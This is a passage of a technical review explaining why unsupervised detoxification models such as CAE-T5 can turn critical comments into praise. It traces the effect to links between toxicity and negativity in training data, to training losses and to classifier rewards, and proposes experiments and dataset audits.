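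Toxic comments are rare, so researchers often search for them by keyword. The offensiveness data that Kang and Hovy used came from a 2017 collection of tweets containing terms from a hate-speech lexicon. About 83% of its tweets are hateful or offensive, compared with 11.7% of the election tweets. A collection like this can contain little ordinary, civil disagreement. Civil Comments avoids this problem because its comments were not selected by keyword.

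In Grimminger and Klinger's first trial, two annotators agreed about offensive language no more often than by chance. The researchers then wrote more detailed guidelines that stressed name-calling, and agreement rose to 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After another discussion, which added abbreviated swearing such as "BS", it reached 0.73. The rules made the labels more consistent, but they also tied "offensive" more closely to attacks on an opponent.

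Other rules weaken the link. The moderation tool behind the Reddit labels gives a high risk level to any mention of sexual body parts, even in a positive message. Brassard-Gourdeau suggests that such labels may explain why Reddit had the lowest correlation of the three. He also studied only kinds of toxicity such as insults, bullying and hate speech, leaving out fraud and child grooming, where the writer is more likely to sound friendly. Including those would presumably make toxic messages look less negative on average.

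Mohammad and colleagues set aside 28% of their tweets because annotators disagreed about stance. These probably included many of the tweets whose stance was hardest to infer from tone.

Removing the middle of a scale, as Laugier and colleagues did with their toxicity scores, has a more predictable effect. If sentiment falls steadily as toxicity rises, with the same scatter at every level, the strength of the correlation after such filtering is

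r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

Here r is the correlation before filtering, ignoring its minus sign, and k is how many times wider the spread of toxicity scores becomes after filtering. If the correlation started at 0.32, as in the Kaggle data, and the filter made the spread one and a half times as wide, the correlation would rise to about 0.45. Nobody has reported the real values for Civil Comments, so this example shows only that the filter could have noticeably strengthened the link without any change in how people write.

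### What classifiers learn from the links

A classifier can mistake words that often appear in abuse for abuse, as the early Perspective model did with "gay". Friendly swearing causes similar errors. Grimminger and Klinger trained a version of BERT to detect offensive tweets. It flagged "He's a badass!!!", which expressed admiration for Trump, but missed a tweet that compared the Democrats to the Nazis without swearing. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate errors and did not count how often each kind occurred. Overall, the classifier found 54% of the offensive tweets, and 52% of the tweets it flagged were offensive.

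The training data made a much larger difference. Grimminger and Klinger trained the same kind of classifier on three collections and tested each version on the election tweets.

| Training data | Inoffensive election tweets wrongly flagged | Offensive election tweets found |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 tweets, found with a hate-speech lexicon | 93% | 75% |
| 2019 posts from Twitter and Facebook, found with hashtags and keywords | 23% | 53% |
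| Election tweets | 6% | 54% |

The first classifier was trained on mostly offensive tweets and labelled nearly everything offensive. It scored 98 out of 100 at detecting offensive tweets in its own collection, so a test on similar data would not have exposed the problem. The researchers blame the imbalance between the labels. These figures are therefore good evidence that data collection can cause false alarms, but they don't show that the classifier confused toxicity with criticism in particular.

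Stance classifiers make a related mistake when they respond to hostile words regardless of their target. In one tweet from the election data, a user begged Trump not to let Biden win and added obscene insults against Biden and Kamala Harris. The researchers' stance classifier labelled the tweet as against Trump, and they suggest that the insults may have caused the error. The classifier was also worse at recognising opposition than support, with F1 scores of 79 and 89 for Trump and 64 and 91 for Biden. The small number of tweets against Biden may explain part of the gap in his scores.

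The classifier that Mohammad and colleagues built shows the same weakness on a larger scale. It scored 62.5 on stance when a tweet's opinion was about the target, but only 37.9 when the opinion was about someone or something else. A sentiment classifier of the same design scored about 76 on both kinds of tweet, so the language was no harder to read. The stance classifier may have detected an opinion without identifying what it implied for the target. But such tweets also require background knowledge, such as which politicians are rivals, and a simple classifier would do poorly on them even if it did not rely on sentiment. Adding information from sentiment word lists slightly lowered the stance classifier's overall score, from 58.0 to 56.4.

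Hiding the target is a cleaner test, because a classifier given only the tweet should do badly if the task really depends on both. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) found in *tWT–WT* that such classifiers did well on several public collections of tweets. According to the *tWT–WT* code repository, a simple one matched human performance on one collection and was right more than two-thirds of the time on various others. This is direct evidence that stance datasets allow shortcuts, but it doesn't by itself show that sentiment is the shortcut, because particular words or topics could also reveal the answer.

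*Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) gives two example tweets in which the words "ridiculous" and "haven't" seem to have misled a BERT classifier. "Ridiculous" is negative and often part of an attack, but it does not indicate which side the writer is on. The same study found that always choosing the most common stance for each target scored 67%, about as well as the BERT classifier. Some of the apparent skill of stance classifiers may therefore come from lopsided data rather than tone. In *What you say and how you say it*, Hartland, Braun and colleagues (2025) ask directly whether sentiment biases stance detection in political texts.

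These classifiers only label text. The closest evidence about generating text comes from Kang and Hovy, who used their classifiers to steer GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They requested each combination of positive or negative sentiment with polite or impolite language, and people rated from 1 to 5 how well the output matched the request.

| Requested text | Polite | Impolite |
|---|---|---|
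| Positive | 3.11 | 2.45 |
| Negative | 2.52 | 2.89 |

Negative but polite text, which a detoxification system must write when the original comment is critical, scored well below text that was both positive and polite. The same two mismatched combinations had the lowest correlations in the million tweets. These results are not independent evidence, because the classifiers that steered GPT-2 also labelled the tweets. The GPT-2 task also differed from detoxification, because the model continued short prompts such as "Humans are" and had no original comment whose position it had to keep.

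## How can that link make a model turn criticism into praise?

Laugier and colleagues did not explain how a link between toxicity and negativity would lead to position reversal. The plausible explanation given here is reasoned from how rewriting models learn rather than shown by experiment, and its percentages are illustrative unless they come from a named study. To keep the arithmetic simple, the explanation assumes that every comment is either critical or approving, so sentiment and stance always agree. Real comments often break this assumption.

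### Two collections do not determine one rewrite

Unpaired data show what toxic and civil comments look like as groups, but not which civil comment is the right rewrite of a given toxic one. Suppose half the toxic comments and half the civil comments are critical. A model that keeps every writer's position will produce civil comments, half of them critical, but so will a model that reverses every position. Both models therefore match the share of critical comments in the data equally well.

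This is a problem of identifiability, or whether the data can single out the correct answer. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) introduced CycleGAN, an image-translation system that inspired the cycle-consistency loss in CAE-T5, in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. They described the same problem for images, noting that infinitely many mappings produce the same group of outputs.

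Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) give a simple case in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*. Suppose the inputs follow a bell curve with average μ. The mirror-image function m(x) = 2μ − x turns every high value into a low one, but the curve stays the same. If g is the correct translation, applying m and then g gives the same distribution of outputs as g alone, but almost every individual output is wrong. In their demonstration, existing systems that were supposed to rotate pictures of handwritten digits sometimes returned a different digit.

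Swapping praise and blame is a similar mirror image, but real language is less symmetrical than a bell curve, which makes the swap easier to detect. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) proved in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* that some simple translations cannot be recovered when content follows a single bell curve, but can be when it follows a mixture of different bell curves. Similarly, if civil commenters mostly praise teachers and criticise politicians, a model that reversed everything would produce comments that mostly criticise teachers and praise politicians, which would visibly differ from the data.

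Unpaired methods also tend to learn small changes, according to *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019), which may be why they often work. But replacing "stupid" with "interesting" is also a small change, so this tendency does little to preserve the writer's position.

The link between toxicity and negativity makes the problem worse. Shen and colleagues assume that both collections have the same distribution of content and differ only in style. Criticism is content, so this assumption is false if toxic comments are critical more often than civil ones. Faithful rewrites of the toxic comments would then be critical more often than the comments in the civil collection, and a model that reverses some positions would fit the data better than a faithful model, rather than equally well.

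Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single correct pair can be enough to identify the right translation if each feature of the input affects only a few features of the output. Their proof also assumes that faithful translations of the first collection would resemble the second, so it offers no guarantee for collections of toxic and civil comments that differ in how critical they are.

### At least 40 reversals in every 100 comments

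Suppose that 90% of toxic comments and 50% of civil comments are critical, and that a model's rewrites of toxic comments must, as a group, resemble the civil comments. Of every 100 toxic comments, 90 are critical, but only 50 of the rewrites can be.

Let a be the number of critical comments that the model makes approving, and b the number of approving comments that it makes critical. Then

90 − a + b = 50, so a = 40 + b

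Since b can't be negative, the model must turn at least 40 critical comments into approving ones. The table compares three ways of rewriting 100 toxic comments when half the comments in the civil collection are critical.

| Rule the model follows | Critical rewrites if 50 originals are critical | Critical rewrites if 90 originals are critical |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every position | 50 (matches) | 90 (too many) |
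| Reverse every position | 50 (matches) | 10 (too few) |
| Reverse 40 critical comments | 10 (too few) | 50 (matches) |

In Grimminger and Klinger's election tweets, offensive tweets opposed the candidate more often than inoffensive ones did, by about 10 percentage points for Trump and 22 for Biden, though the Biden figure is probably inflated. A model that rewrote the offensive tweets to match the inoffensive ones' rate of opposition exactly would have to reverse the stance of at least that many of every 100 offensive tweets that took a side.

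If comments can also be neutral, some of the 40 could lose their criticism without becoming praise. "Dubya was a republican" would count towards the total, but it does not reverse a position.

The minimum applies only to methods that match distributions, which train the model to make its rewrites resemble the target collection as a group. Many such methods use a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the model's outputs from real examples while the model learns to produce outputs that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. If half of the civil comments are critical but 90% of the rewrites are, the discriminator can use criticism as a sign that a comment is a rewrite. The model can then get more rewrites classified as real by writing praise.

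Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, observed this effect in synthetic brain scans. They trained CycleGAN to convert one type of scan into another. Half of the source scans showed a tumour. The researchers varied the share of target scans with tumours from 0% to 100% in 11 settings and trained a new model for each.

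They then ran the same test scans through every model. As tumours became more common in the target collection, a separate classifier found them in more of the converted scans. A model trained only on healthy target scans removed tumours, and one trained only on tumour scans added them. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trend was clear. A third type of model, trained by comparing matched pairs pixel by pixel, showed the least bias.

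In practice, the match is rarely exact. *Contrastive Learning for Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation* (2020) examined systems that turn horses into zebras. In the training photos, zebras filled about 37% of the picture and horses 18%, because more of the zebra photos were close-ups. CycleGAN hardly changed the animals' size, and its zebras filled 19% of the picture. A newer method enlarged the animals, and its zebras filled 31%. The newer method therefore matched the target photos better but made a larger unwanted change. For comments, if 60% of a model's rewrites were still critical, the model would need to reverse the sentiment of at least 30 in 100 comments, instead of the 40 needed for an exact match.

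The argument applies to cross-alignment, the method of Shen and colleagues, because it uses discriminators. It is one of the older systems that Laugier and colleagues retrained on news comments. CAE-T5 has no discriminator, so its reversals need a different explanation. No part of its training compares its rewrites as a group with the civil collection, so it could keep all 90 critical comments critical without a penalty for the mismatch.

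### How a civil decoder fills the gap left by an insult

Repairing damaged civil sentences teaches CAE-T5 which words civil commenters tend to use in a given place. When it later has to rewrite "stupid comment", it draws on those words to describe the comment.

*On Text Style Transfer via Style Masked Language Models* (2022) describes a system that explicitly fills gaps. It blanks out the words that carry the style, and a decoder trained to restore sentences in their own style fills the blanks in the new style. CAE-T5 doesn't blank out the insult when it rewrites a comment, so describing its task as filling a gap is a simplification.

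He, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Formulation of Unsupervised Text Style Transfer*, provide the mathematics. They treat each sentence as if it came from an unseen counterpart in the other style. For detoxification, the probability of a civil rewrite y, given a toxic comment x, would be

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p_civil(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how well y accounts for the original comment, and the second is how common y is in civil text. A rewrite can therefore score highest because it matches the original well or just because it is common in civil text.

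Suppose only two words can fill the gap, an approving one such as "interesting" and a critical one such as "weak". In civil comments, the approving word fills this gap 70% of the time and the critical one 30%. Suppose also that the information the decoder receives about the original favours the critical word by 2 to 1. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows change only how common each word is.

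| How often the critical word fills the gap | Weight of the critical word | Weight of the approving word | Probability of the critical word | Most likely rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.6 / 1.3 = 46% | Praise |
| 50% | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.0 / 1.5 = 67% | Criticism |
| 90% | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 1.8 / 1.9 = 95% | Criticism |

In the first row, the original comment points towards criticism, but the model still writes praise because praise is more common in civil text. The evidence would have to favour criticism by more than 7 to 3 to make the model write criticism. With balanced data, the evidence in the first row is enough to do so.

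The last row shows why the starting point is wrong. The civil collection contains what civil people say, but a rewriting model needs to estimate what toxic commenters would say if they were civil. If 90% of toxic commenters are critical, the model should start from 90%, not 30%.

CAE-T5 uses greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next word, and this can exaggerate the bias. In the first row, a model that sampled words according to their probabilities would keep the criticism in 46 of 100 such comments, while a greedy one would keep it in none. Greedy decoding can also favor criticism, because it compares the probabilities of individual words, not the totals for praise and criticism. If several approving words split the 54% evenly and "weak" had the whole 46%, the model would choose "weak".

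The surrounding words also affect whether the criticism survives. "Suggesting that people change their commute times is stupid" became a sentence ending in "is not helpful", perhaps because civil writers often finish such a thought that way. Even the very short "the poll is garbage" stayed critical, becoming "the poll is fake news". The rewrite depends on how civil people describe a poll, which may be quite different from how they describe a comment or a flag.

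The 2-to-1 ratio is the least certain number in the calculation. The evidence for criticism could be that weak, even though "stupid" is obviously negative, because the decoder receives only z, the list of numbers that summarises the comment. Laugier and colleagues assumed that z could represent a comment's content rather than its toxicity, citing another team's visualisation of a similar model. If the encoder leaves out toxicity, it may also leave out the negative meaning of "stupid", since the same word carries both. Nobody has measured how much evidence of the writer's opinion survives in z, and some of it may disappear for reasons unrelated to the dataset.

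There is better evidence that language models copy associations from their training data. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, built a collection of Yelp reviews in which 90% of restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of other reviews were negative. They trained a model on it to write reviews with a requested sentiment. The request did not mention the type of business, but the model's reviews followed the biased pattern 78.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. Human raters found 73% for a similar model. By analogy, a model asked only for civility could also add the approval that often accompanies it. Hu and Li's model wrote new reviews instead of rewriting existing ones, though, so no original text constrained its output.

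### Why translating back can miss a reversal

CAE-T5's cycle-consistency loss is meant to preserve content by penalizing the model when it can't recover the original comment from its rewrite. Suppose the model rewrites "stupid comment" as "interesting comment" and then, when converting it back under the code "toxic:", gives "stupid" a probability of 0.9. The penalty for that word is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. A faithful rewrite such as "weak comment" would get the same penalty if the model recovered "stupid" from it equally well. The loss measures whether the model can undo a change, and the model can easily undo a reversal of meaning that it makes consistently.

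Mathematical results also show that cycle consistency doesn't guarantee that a rewrite keeps its meaning. *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* notes that neither matching distributions nor making a translation reversible guarantees this. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) proves that, when the data have symmetries, several different translations can reach zero loss. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in a simpler, linear setting. These results don't show that a model will turn criticism into praise.

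CycleGAN's mistakes show that the problem occurs in practice. Zhu and colleagues found that it often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, because both of its losses could be just as low for a sunset as for a daytime scene. When it labelled the objects in street photographs, it sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings. The researchers suggested that fixing such swaps might require some information about what the images mean.

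The link between toxicity and negativity weakens the check further. Suppose a rewrite contains no trace of whether the original was critical. If half of toxic comments were critical, the model would have to guess when translating back, and its average loss would be about 0.69. If 90% of them are critical, it can assume criticism whenever it sees the code "toxic:", and the average loss falls to about 0.33. The stronger the link, the less the loss rises when a rewrite drops the writer's position.

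Cycle consistency may even teach the model to reverse positions. Half of CAE-T5's training batches are civil, so the model also writes toxic versions of civil sentences and learns to recover the originals. He et al. describe this kind of training, called back-translation, as building an artificial set of paired examples. The quality of these pairs depends on what the model changes when it makes a sentence toxic.

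Some of the printed examples suggest how a model could learn to turn criticism into praise. When asked for a toxic version of "this is a great article that hits the nail on the head", the trained CAE-T5 changed "great" to "stupid" and left the rest alone. If it did the same during training, the next step would teach it to turn "stupid article" back into "great article" under the code "civil:". Its rewrites later contained this kind of reversal. By contrast, the model only added the word "stupid" to "all of canada is paying for that decision", and removing it again would teach the model to keep the complaint.

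The proportion of each kind of pair depends on the civil collection. If half of the civil sentences were approving and the model made each of these toxic by turning it into an attack, half of the artificial pairs would teach it to rewrite an attack as praise. If most civil sentences were critical, most pairs would teach it polite criticism. Training on pairs that match attacks with praise may be the most direct way the data causes reversals, because it requires no discriminator and uses the same toxic-to-civil task the model later performs. Laugier and colleagues did not publish the intermediate rewrites from training, so it is unclear how often such pairs arose.

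### When a toxicity classifier provides the reward

Some systems, including the IBM team's, use a classifier during training to push the model towards civil rewrites. The classifier scores each sentence separately, so it doesn't force the rewrites as a group to match the civil collection. But it can still push the model towards praise if it has learned to treat negativity as a sign of toxicity.

Suppose the classifier gives "weak comment" an 80% chance of being civil and "interesting comment" 98%. Both pass as civil at the usual threshold of 50%. But if the reward is the logarithm of the probability, as in many systems, the first gets a reward of −0.22 and the second −0.02. Training then pushes the model towards "interesting comment", even though the criticism was already polite. A separate reward for preserving content could outweigh this difference, but only if it fell when criticism became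 praise.

Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, found that a model can exploit associations between words and sentiment in its training data. They trained a model to reverse the sentiment of Amazon reviews, with a classifier supplying part of the reward. The word "game" appeared in the training data 58 times in positive reviews and 7,548 times in negative ones. When rewriting 500 positive reviews as negative, one version of the model used "game" 291 times. It changed a sentence about cooking beef bolognese in the oven to say the cooking took place "in the game", and the classifier labeled the result negative.

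The classifier accepted 83.2% of that version's rewrites but only 43% of those written by people. The model was also rewarded for staying close to the original meaning, but this did not prevent these substitutions. The word "game" is unrelated to whether a review is negative, but approval is somewhat more common in civil comments, so a toxicity classifier's preference for it would have more basis in the data. That could make the bias harder to notice, because "interesting comment" reads naturally.

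Hu and Li warn that a classifier trained on biased data will be biased too, but their results are mixed on whether this makes the final model worse. One version of their system used such a classifier without their additional corrections for bias. On the Yelp reviews, its output followed the biased pattern 89.2% of the time, compared with 78.7% for the ordinary language model. On a collection of biographies that linked gender with occupation, the rates were 70.1% and 84.7%, respectively. The two systems differed in more than the classifier, so neither comparison isolates the classifier's effect.

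## Is the link in the data really the cause of the reversals?

Nobody has directly tested whether the link causes the reversals. The link between toxicity and negativity probably pushes mistaken rewrites towards praise, but a model could also reverse a position for other reasons. CAE-T5 may lose the writer's opinion when it compresses a comment, or confuse words with opposite meanings. Some insults may have no civil equivalent, and the training sentences may have been too extreme. Each of these explanations fits some of the published mistakes, and most fit better when combined with the link.

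### Lost content

Compression could also cause reversals. CAE-T5's decoder works from z, a list of numbers that summarises the comment. If z doesn't record that the comment was critical, the decoder can't reliably preserve the criticism. Reversals caused this way should appear alongside other lost content, especially in long comments, and should become rarer if the decoder has access to the original. Laugier and colleagues did find more hallucination in longer comments, but their clearest reversals are in very short ones, such as "stupid comment", which should be easy to compress.

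Lost content also doesn't explain why the model substitutes praise. It complements the correlation explanation, because compression removes the evidence of the writer's opinion and the civil collection determines what replaces it.

We can't tell from the direction of the printed reversals whether the link in the data caused them. Nearly all the toxic comments in the examples are critical, so CAE-T5 had little praise to turn into criticism. One exception praised Trump and insulted his opponents, and the rewrite still praised him.

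The size of z can't be the only factor, because it is the same whichever way the model rewrites. Similarity to the original was 54.3% when CAE-T5 made civil comments toxic, but 70.0% when it made toxic comments civil. Adding toxicity may require bigger changes than removing it.

A system without this kind of compression made a similar mistake. Dale, Voronov and colleagues tested Mask&Infill in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021). The system blanks out offensive words and fills the gaps with a language model. It changed "this whole article is bullshit" to "this whole article is compelling". It also replaced "stupid" with "compelling" in another sentence, so the model may just tend to fill gaps with that word. These examples don't rule out lost content as the cause, because blanking out an insult also hides the writer's verdict from the model.

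### Words with opposite meanings

Language models learn what words mean largely from the words around them. Opposites such as "fast" and "slow" appear in similar sentences, so a model can treat them as near substitutes. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) describes word representations designed to tell opposites from synonyms, and even these had an average precision of only 0.66 to 0.76. *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) reports that when researchers prompted models such as BERT for synonyms and opposites of the same word, the answers overlapped by more than 55%. However, *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) reports that ordinary word representations do contain some information that distinguishes synonyms from opposites.

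Dale and colleagues' own work includes a possible case in detoxification. Their system, CondBERT, uses BERT to suggest replacements for toxic words. In a diagram of the system, the suggestions for "hate" in "they are all commies who hate the USA" are "love", "live in" and "disagree with". The researchers report that BERT needs no training on toxic and civil text for this task, so "love" could come from general language use rather than from a link in a comment dataset. However, CondBERT also penalises words that a toxicity classifier associates with toxic comments, which could favour "love" over a negative word.

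If this confusion were the main cause, reversals would continue even when the training data had no link between toxicity and negativity. The model would also swap opposites that have nothing to do with approval, such as "before" and "after". The explanation fits the comment cursing the flag, which the model turned into "i love the flag". It fits the other clear reversals less well, because "interesting" is not the opposite of "stupid", and "important" is not the opposite of "idiotic".

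A looser version of this explanation is that the model picks any adjective that fits the sentence. That covers these cases, but it doesn't explain why the adjectives are approving. A collection of civil comments with plenty of praise would explain that.

### Insults with no civil equivalent

Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that some toxic comments may be impossible to make civil without changing them beyond recognition. They give the example "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture". Raters had judged the comment toxic, but a later group of annotators did not agree on any particular words that made it so. The complaint itself seems to be the problem, so a civil version would have to drop part of it.

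If this were the main cause, people would struggle with the same comments the model does, and rewrites would usually lose the criticism, as "Dubya was a republican" does, rather than turn it into praise. The rating instructions in *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) describe some loss as inevitable and allow "idiot" to become "person", but a rewrite counts as different if its main intent has changed.

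Even good rewrites tend to be less negative than the originals. *AraDetox* (2026), a study of Arabic posts, found this drop in rewrites by GPT and Gemini models. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the original posts as negative. That share fell after rewriting, more when the models wrote in Modern Standard Arabic than when they wrote in dialect. A drop in negativity is therefore weak evidence that a rewrite reversed the writer's position or that the dataset is biased.

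The clearest reversals occurred even though the criticism could have been expressed civilly. For example, "stupid comment" could have become "weak comment". One crowd worker changed "most of the information is total garbage" to "most of the information is totally useless", which is still harsh criticism. An automatic detector flagged "useless" as toxic, which Pavlopoulos and colleagues considered a mistake.

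### Extreme training examples

Laugier and colleagues discarded sentences with middling toxicity scores, which can strengthen the link between toxicity and negative sentiment. Blaming this filter for the reversals is therefore partly another version of the correlation explanation. The two explanations differ in whether the link comes from how people write or from how the researchers filtered the sentences.

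The filter could also cause reversals without changing the link, by removing examples of heated but civil disagreement. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare filtered and unfiltered collections that contain the same share of critical sentences.

Dale and colleagues used a classifier to find 154,771 toxic sentences, then picked the same number of non-toxic ones at random rather than taking those with the lowest scores. Mask&Infill still produced the word "compelling". This kind of mistake can therefore happen without an extremely civil collection, although such a collection could make it more common.

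### The comparison with SED-T5

Pavlopoulos and colleagues compared CAE-T5 with SED-T5, the model they trained on 2,222 pairs. They used three test sets: the unpaired news sentences, 278 pairs kept out of training, and ToxicSpans. ToxicSpans contains 11,006 toxic posts from Civil Comments in which annotators marked the words that made each post toxic.

| Test set | Civil rewrites, CAE-T5 | Civil rewrites, SED-T5 | Similarity to original, CAE-T5 | Similarity to original, SED-T5 |
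|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired news sentences | 75.0% | 52.2% | 70.0% | 87.9% |
| Paired comments | 94.3% | 94.3% | 32.6% | 65.6% |
| ToxicSpans | 92.9% | 65.6% | 34.5% | 82.1% |

SED-T5 stayed closer to the original text than CAE-T5 on all three datasets, but it left many more comments toxic on two of them. CAE-T5 was trained on single sentences, and ToxicSpans posts average 208 characters, so length may explain its low similarity score there. Length can't explain its equally low score on the paired comments, which were about as short as its training sentences.

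Many of the news sentences contained no obvious insult to replace. A detector trained on the marked posts found no toxic words in 67.4% of the unpaired test sentences, compared with 11.5% of the paired test comments. In ToxicSpans, 48.7% of posts had no marked words. These shares are rough because the detector's F1 score was only 63 out of 100. It also found no toxic words in about half of the full set of 2,778 pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 11.5% for the test portion.

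Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspected that the usual accuracy score rewards CAE-T5 for inventing content when a faithful rewrite is impossible. Their figures are consistent with this. Among news sentences with identifiable toxic words, CAE-T5 made 83.4% civil and SED-T5 67.3%. If the 67.4% figure is right, then among sentences without such words, CAE-T5 must have made about 71% civil and SED-T5 about 45%. CAE-T5's lead would then be larger on these sentences, which were probably harder to rewrite faithfully.

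None of this shows what causes position reversal, because the researchers did not count reversals and the models differed in too many ways. SED-T5 had a correct answer for every training comment and learned from about one-fortieth as many toxic comments as CAE-T5. It is also an ordinary encoder-decoder, so it presumably kept the direct access to the original words that CAE-T5 lacked.

Pairs also remove most of the link between toxicity and negative sentiment. If each civil rewrite keeps the position of its toxic partner, the toxic and civil halves of the data contain the same share of criticism. So even if SED-T5 reversed fewer positions, the improvement could come from the correct answers, access to the original words or the weaker link.

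### Models that exploit a link in their data

The Amazon review model of Liu and colleagues is the clearest example of a rewriting model exploiting an accidental link. One version overused the word "game", which appeared in none of the 500 original reviews and once in the human rewrites. The researchers call this version "adversarial" because its output fooled the classifier.

The classifier that rewarded this version stayed fixed during training. They kept updating the classifier for their final model, which used the word 26 times, down from 291. Two systems from other teams used it 55 and 69 times.

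The counts for "phone" are harder to interpret. The word was about three times as common in positive training reviews as in negative ones, so the model should have added it when making reviews positive. The model does this in one printed example, changing "jeans" to "phones". But the published table shows the opposite pattern, with 190 uses in rewrites of positive reviews and only 4 in rewrites of negative ones. The columns may be swapped in that row.

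The "game" result is only indirect evidence about CAE-T5, which was not trained to satisfy a classifier. Liu and colleagues also did not test what happens when the link is removed, because they changed how the model learned but left the link in the data.

Hu and Li deliberately linked sentiment to the type of business in their Yelp data, and also tested models that rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. A good rewrite would keep the same type of business. Across four systems, the type of business in the rewrite was the one linked to the new sentiment in the data 60% to 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias.

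The two older systems changed the sentiment in only 35% and 44% of cases and often returned the review unchanged, which probably limited their bias. Hu and Li did not measure the same bias in systems trained on balanced data, so the link may not explain all of the bias.

Dabas, Madaan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Transfer of Multiple Style Attributes in Text*, studied rewriting reviews to sound as if a man or a woman had written them. They found that 88.1% of the sentences in their gender-labelled data were informal and expected any model trained on that data to add informality. But men and women wrote informally about equally often, so informality was common throughout the data rather than linked to gender.

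The best precedent is the brain-scan experiment by Cohen and colleagues. For CycleGAN, they varied only the share of target scans with tumours, so the experiment is strong evidence that the data caused the change in the model's output. The finding may not apply to CAE-T5, which has no discriminator. No published study appears to have varied the link between toxicity and stance in the same way.

### An experiment that could decide

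Such a study would train the same model on several sets of comments that differ only in how toxicity and stance are related. People would first label sentences for stance towards a named target. Researchers would then build training sets with the same size, topics, sentence lengths and toxicity scores, but different shares of critical sentences. The correlations below assume equal numbers of toxic and civil sentences.

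| Toxic sentences that are critical | Civil sentences that are critical | Correlation between toxicity and criticism | Reversals expected if the link is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | Few |
| 90% | 50% | 0.44 | Many, from criticism to praise |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | Few |
| 50% | 90% | −0.44 | Many, from praise to criticism |

Every model would rewrite the same toxic test comments, half critical and half approving, so reversals could appear in both directions. The civil collections in the second and third rows are equally critical. If the models for those two rows turned criticism into praise equally often, the amount of praise in the civil collection would matter more than the link. If reversals were common in all four rows, it would be more likely that the models were losing content or confusing opposites.

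A few additions would test the other explanations:

- **Lost content.** Train a second version of each model whose decoder can read the original comment. Laugier and colleagues found that such a model hardly changed its input, so the comparison should include only rewrites that are actually civil.
- **No civil equivalent.** Use test comments for which a person has already written a civil version that keeps the position.
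- **Extreme examples.** Repeat the training with sentences from the middle of the toxicity scale, keeping the share of critical sentences the same.
- **Matching the target collection.** Repeat it with cross-alignment, the method of Shen and colleagues, which trains rewrites to resemble the civil collection as a group and should therefore react more strongly to the link.

The hardest part would be finding enough toxic comments that support their target. Many of these insult the target's opponents, so balancing stance would still leave the toxic collection mostly negative. It would be easier to keep the toxic comments as they are and vary only the civil ones, of which there are millions. The first two rows of the table already do this and would be enough to show whether changing the civil collection affects the number of reversals.

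People would need to count the reversals without knowing which model wrote each rewrite. They should record whether each rewrite kept, softened, lost or reversed the original comment's position, because a single label for "different meaning" would mix reversals with other errors. Several people should judge each rewrite, because when Dale and colleagues asked annotators how well rewrites kept the original content, agreement was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

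Researchers would need about 700 rewrites from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 10% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a larger rise, from 5% to 15%, would require only about 140. They should also train each model several times, because two training runs on the same data can produce different rewrites.

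## How can the bias be detected in a dataset and in rewritten text?

A developer can look for the bias without training several new models. In a dataset, they can count how often toxic comments are also critical and check whether a classifier trained on the comments confuses toxicity with criticism. In rewritten text, they can check whether the writer's position has stayed the same, which the usual automatic scores measure poorly.

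### Counting comments by toxicity and stance

The simplest audit is to have people label a sample of comments for toxicity and stance, then count each combination. An odds ratio summarises the counts: it is the ratio of critical to approving comments among toxic comments, divided by the same ratio among civil comments. An odds ratio of 1 means there is no link, and one above 1 means toxic comments are more likely to be critical than civil ones.

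This invented sample has 1,000 comments on two topics.

| Topic | Toxic, critical | Toxic, approving | Civil, critical | Civil, approving | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tax rise | 160 | 40 | 160 | 40 | 1.0 |
| A street festival | 4 | 16 | 116 | 464 | 1.0 |
| Both | 164 | 56 | 276 | 504 | 5.3 |

Within each topic, toxic and civil comments are equally critical. Across all topics, the ratio is (164 ÷ 56) ÷ (276 ÷ 504), or about 5.3. This strong link arises only because most toxic comments are about the tax, which most people dislike.

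Both results matter because a rewriting model that draws its wording from civil comments about the tax will have plenty of criticism to imitate, while one that draws on civil comments in general will have mostly praise. Links in different directions can also cancel out in the total, so an overall ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a dataset is free of the bias.

The audit is less precise when some combinations are rare. With only 20 toxic comments about the festival, the 95% confidence interval for that odds ratio runs from about 0.3 to 3, so the true link could be substantial in either direction. Researchers can narrow the interval by labeling extra toxic comments, because the odds ratio, unlike a correlation, doesn't depend on the proportion of toxic comments in the sample. For comparison, the odds ratios in Grimminger and Klinger's election tweets are about 1.5 for opposition to Trump and 2.8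 for opposition to Biden.

### When the sentiment labels are automatic

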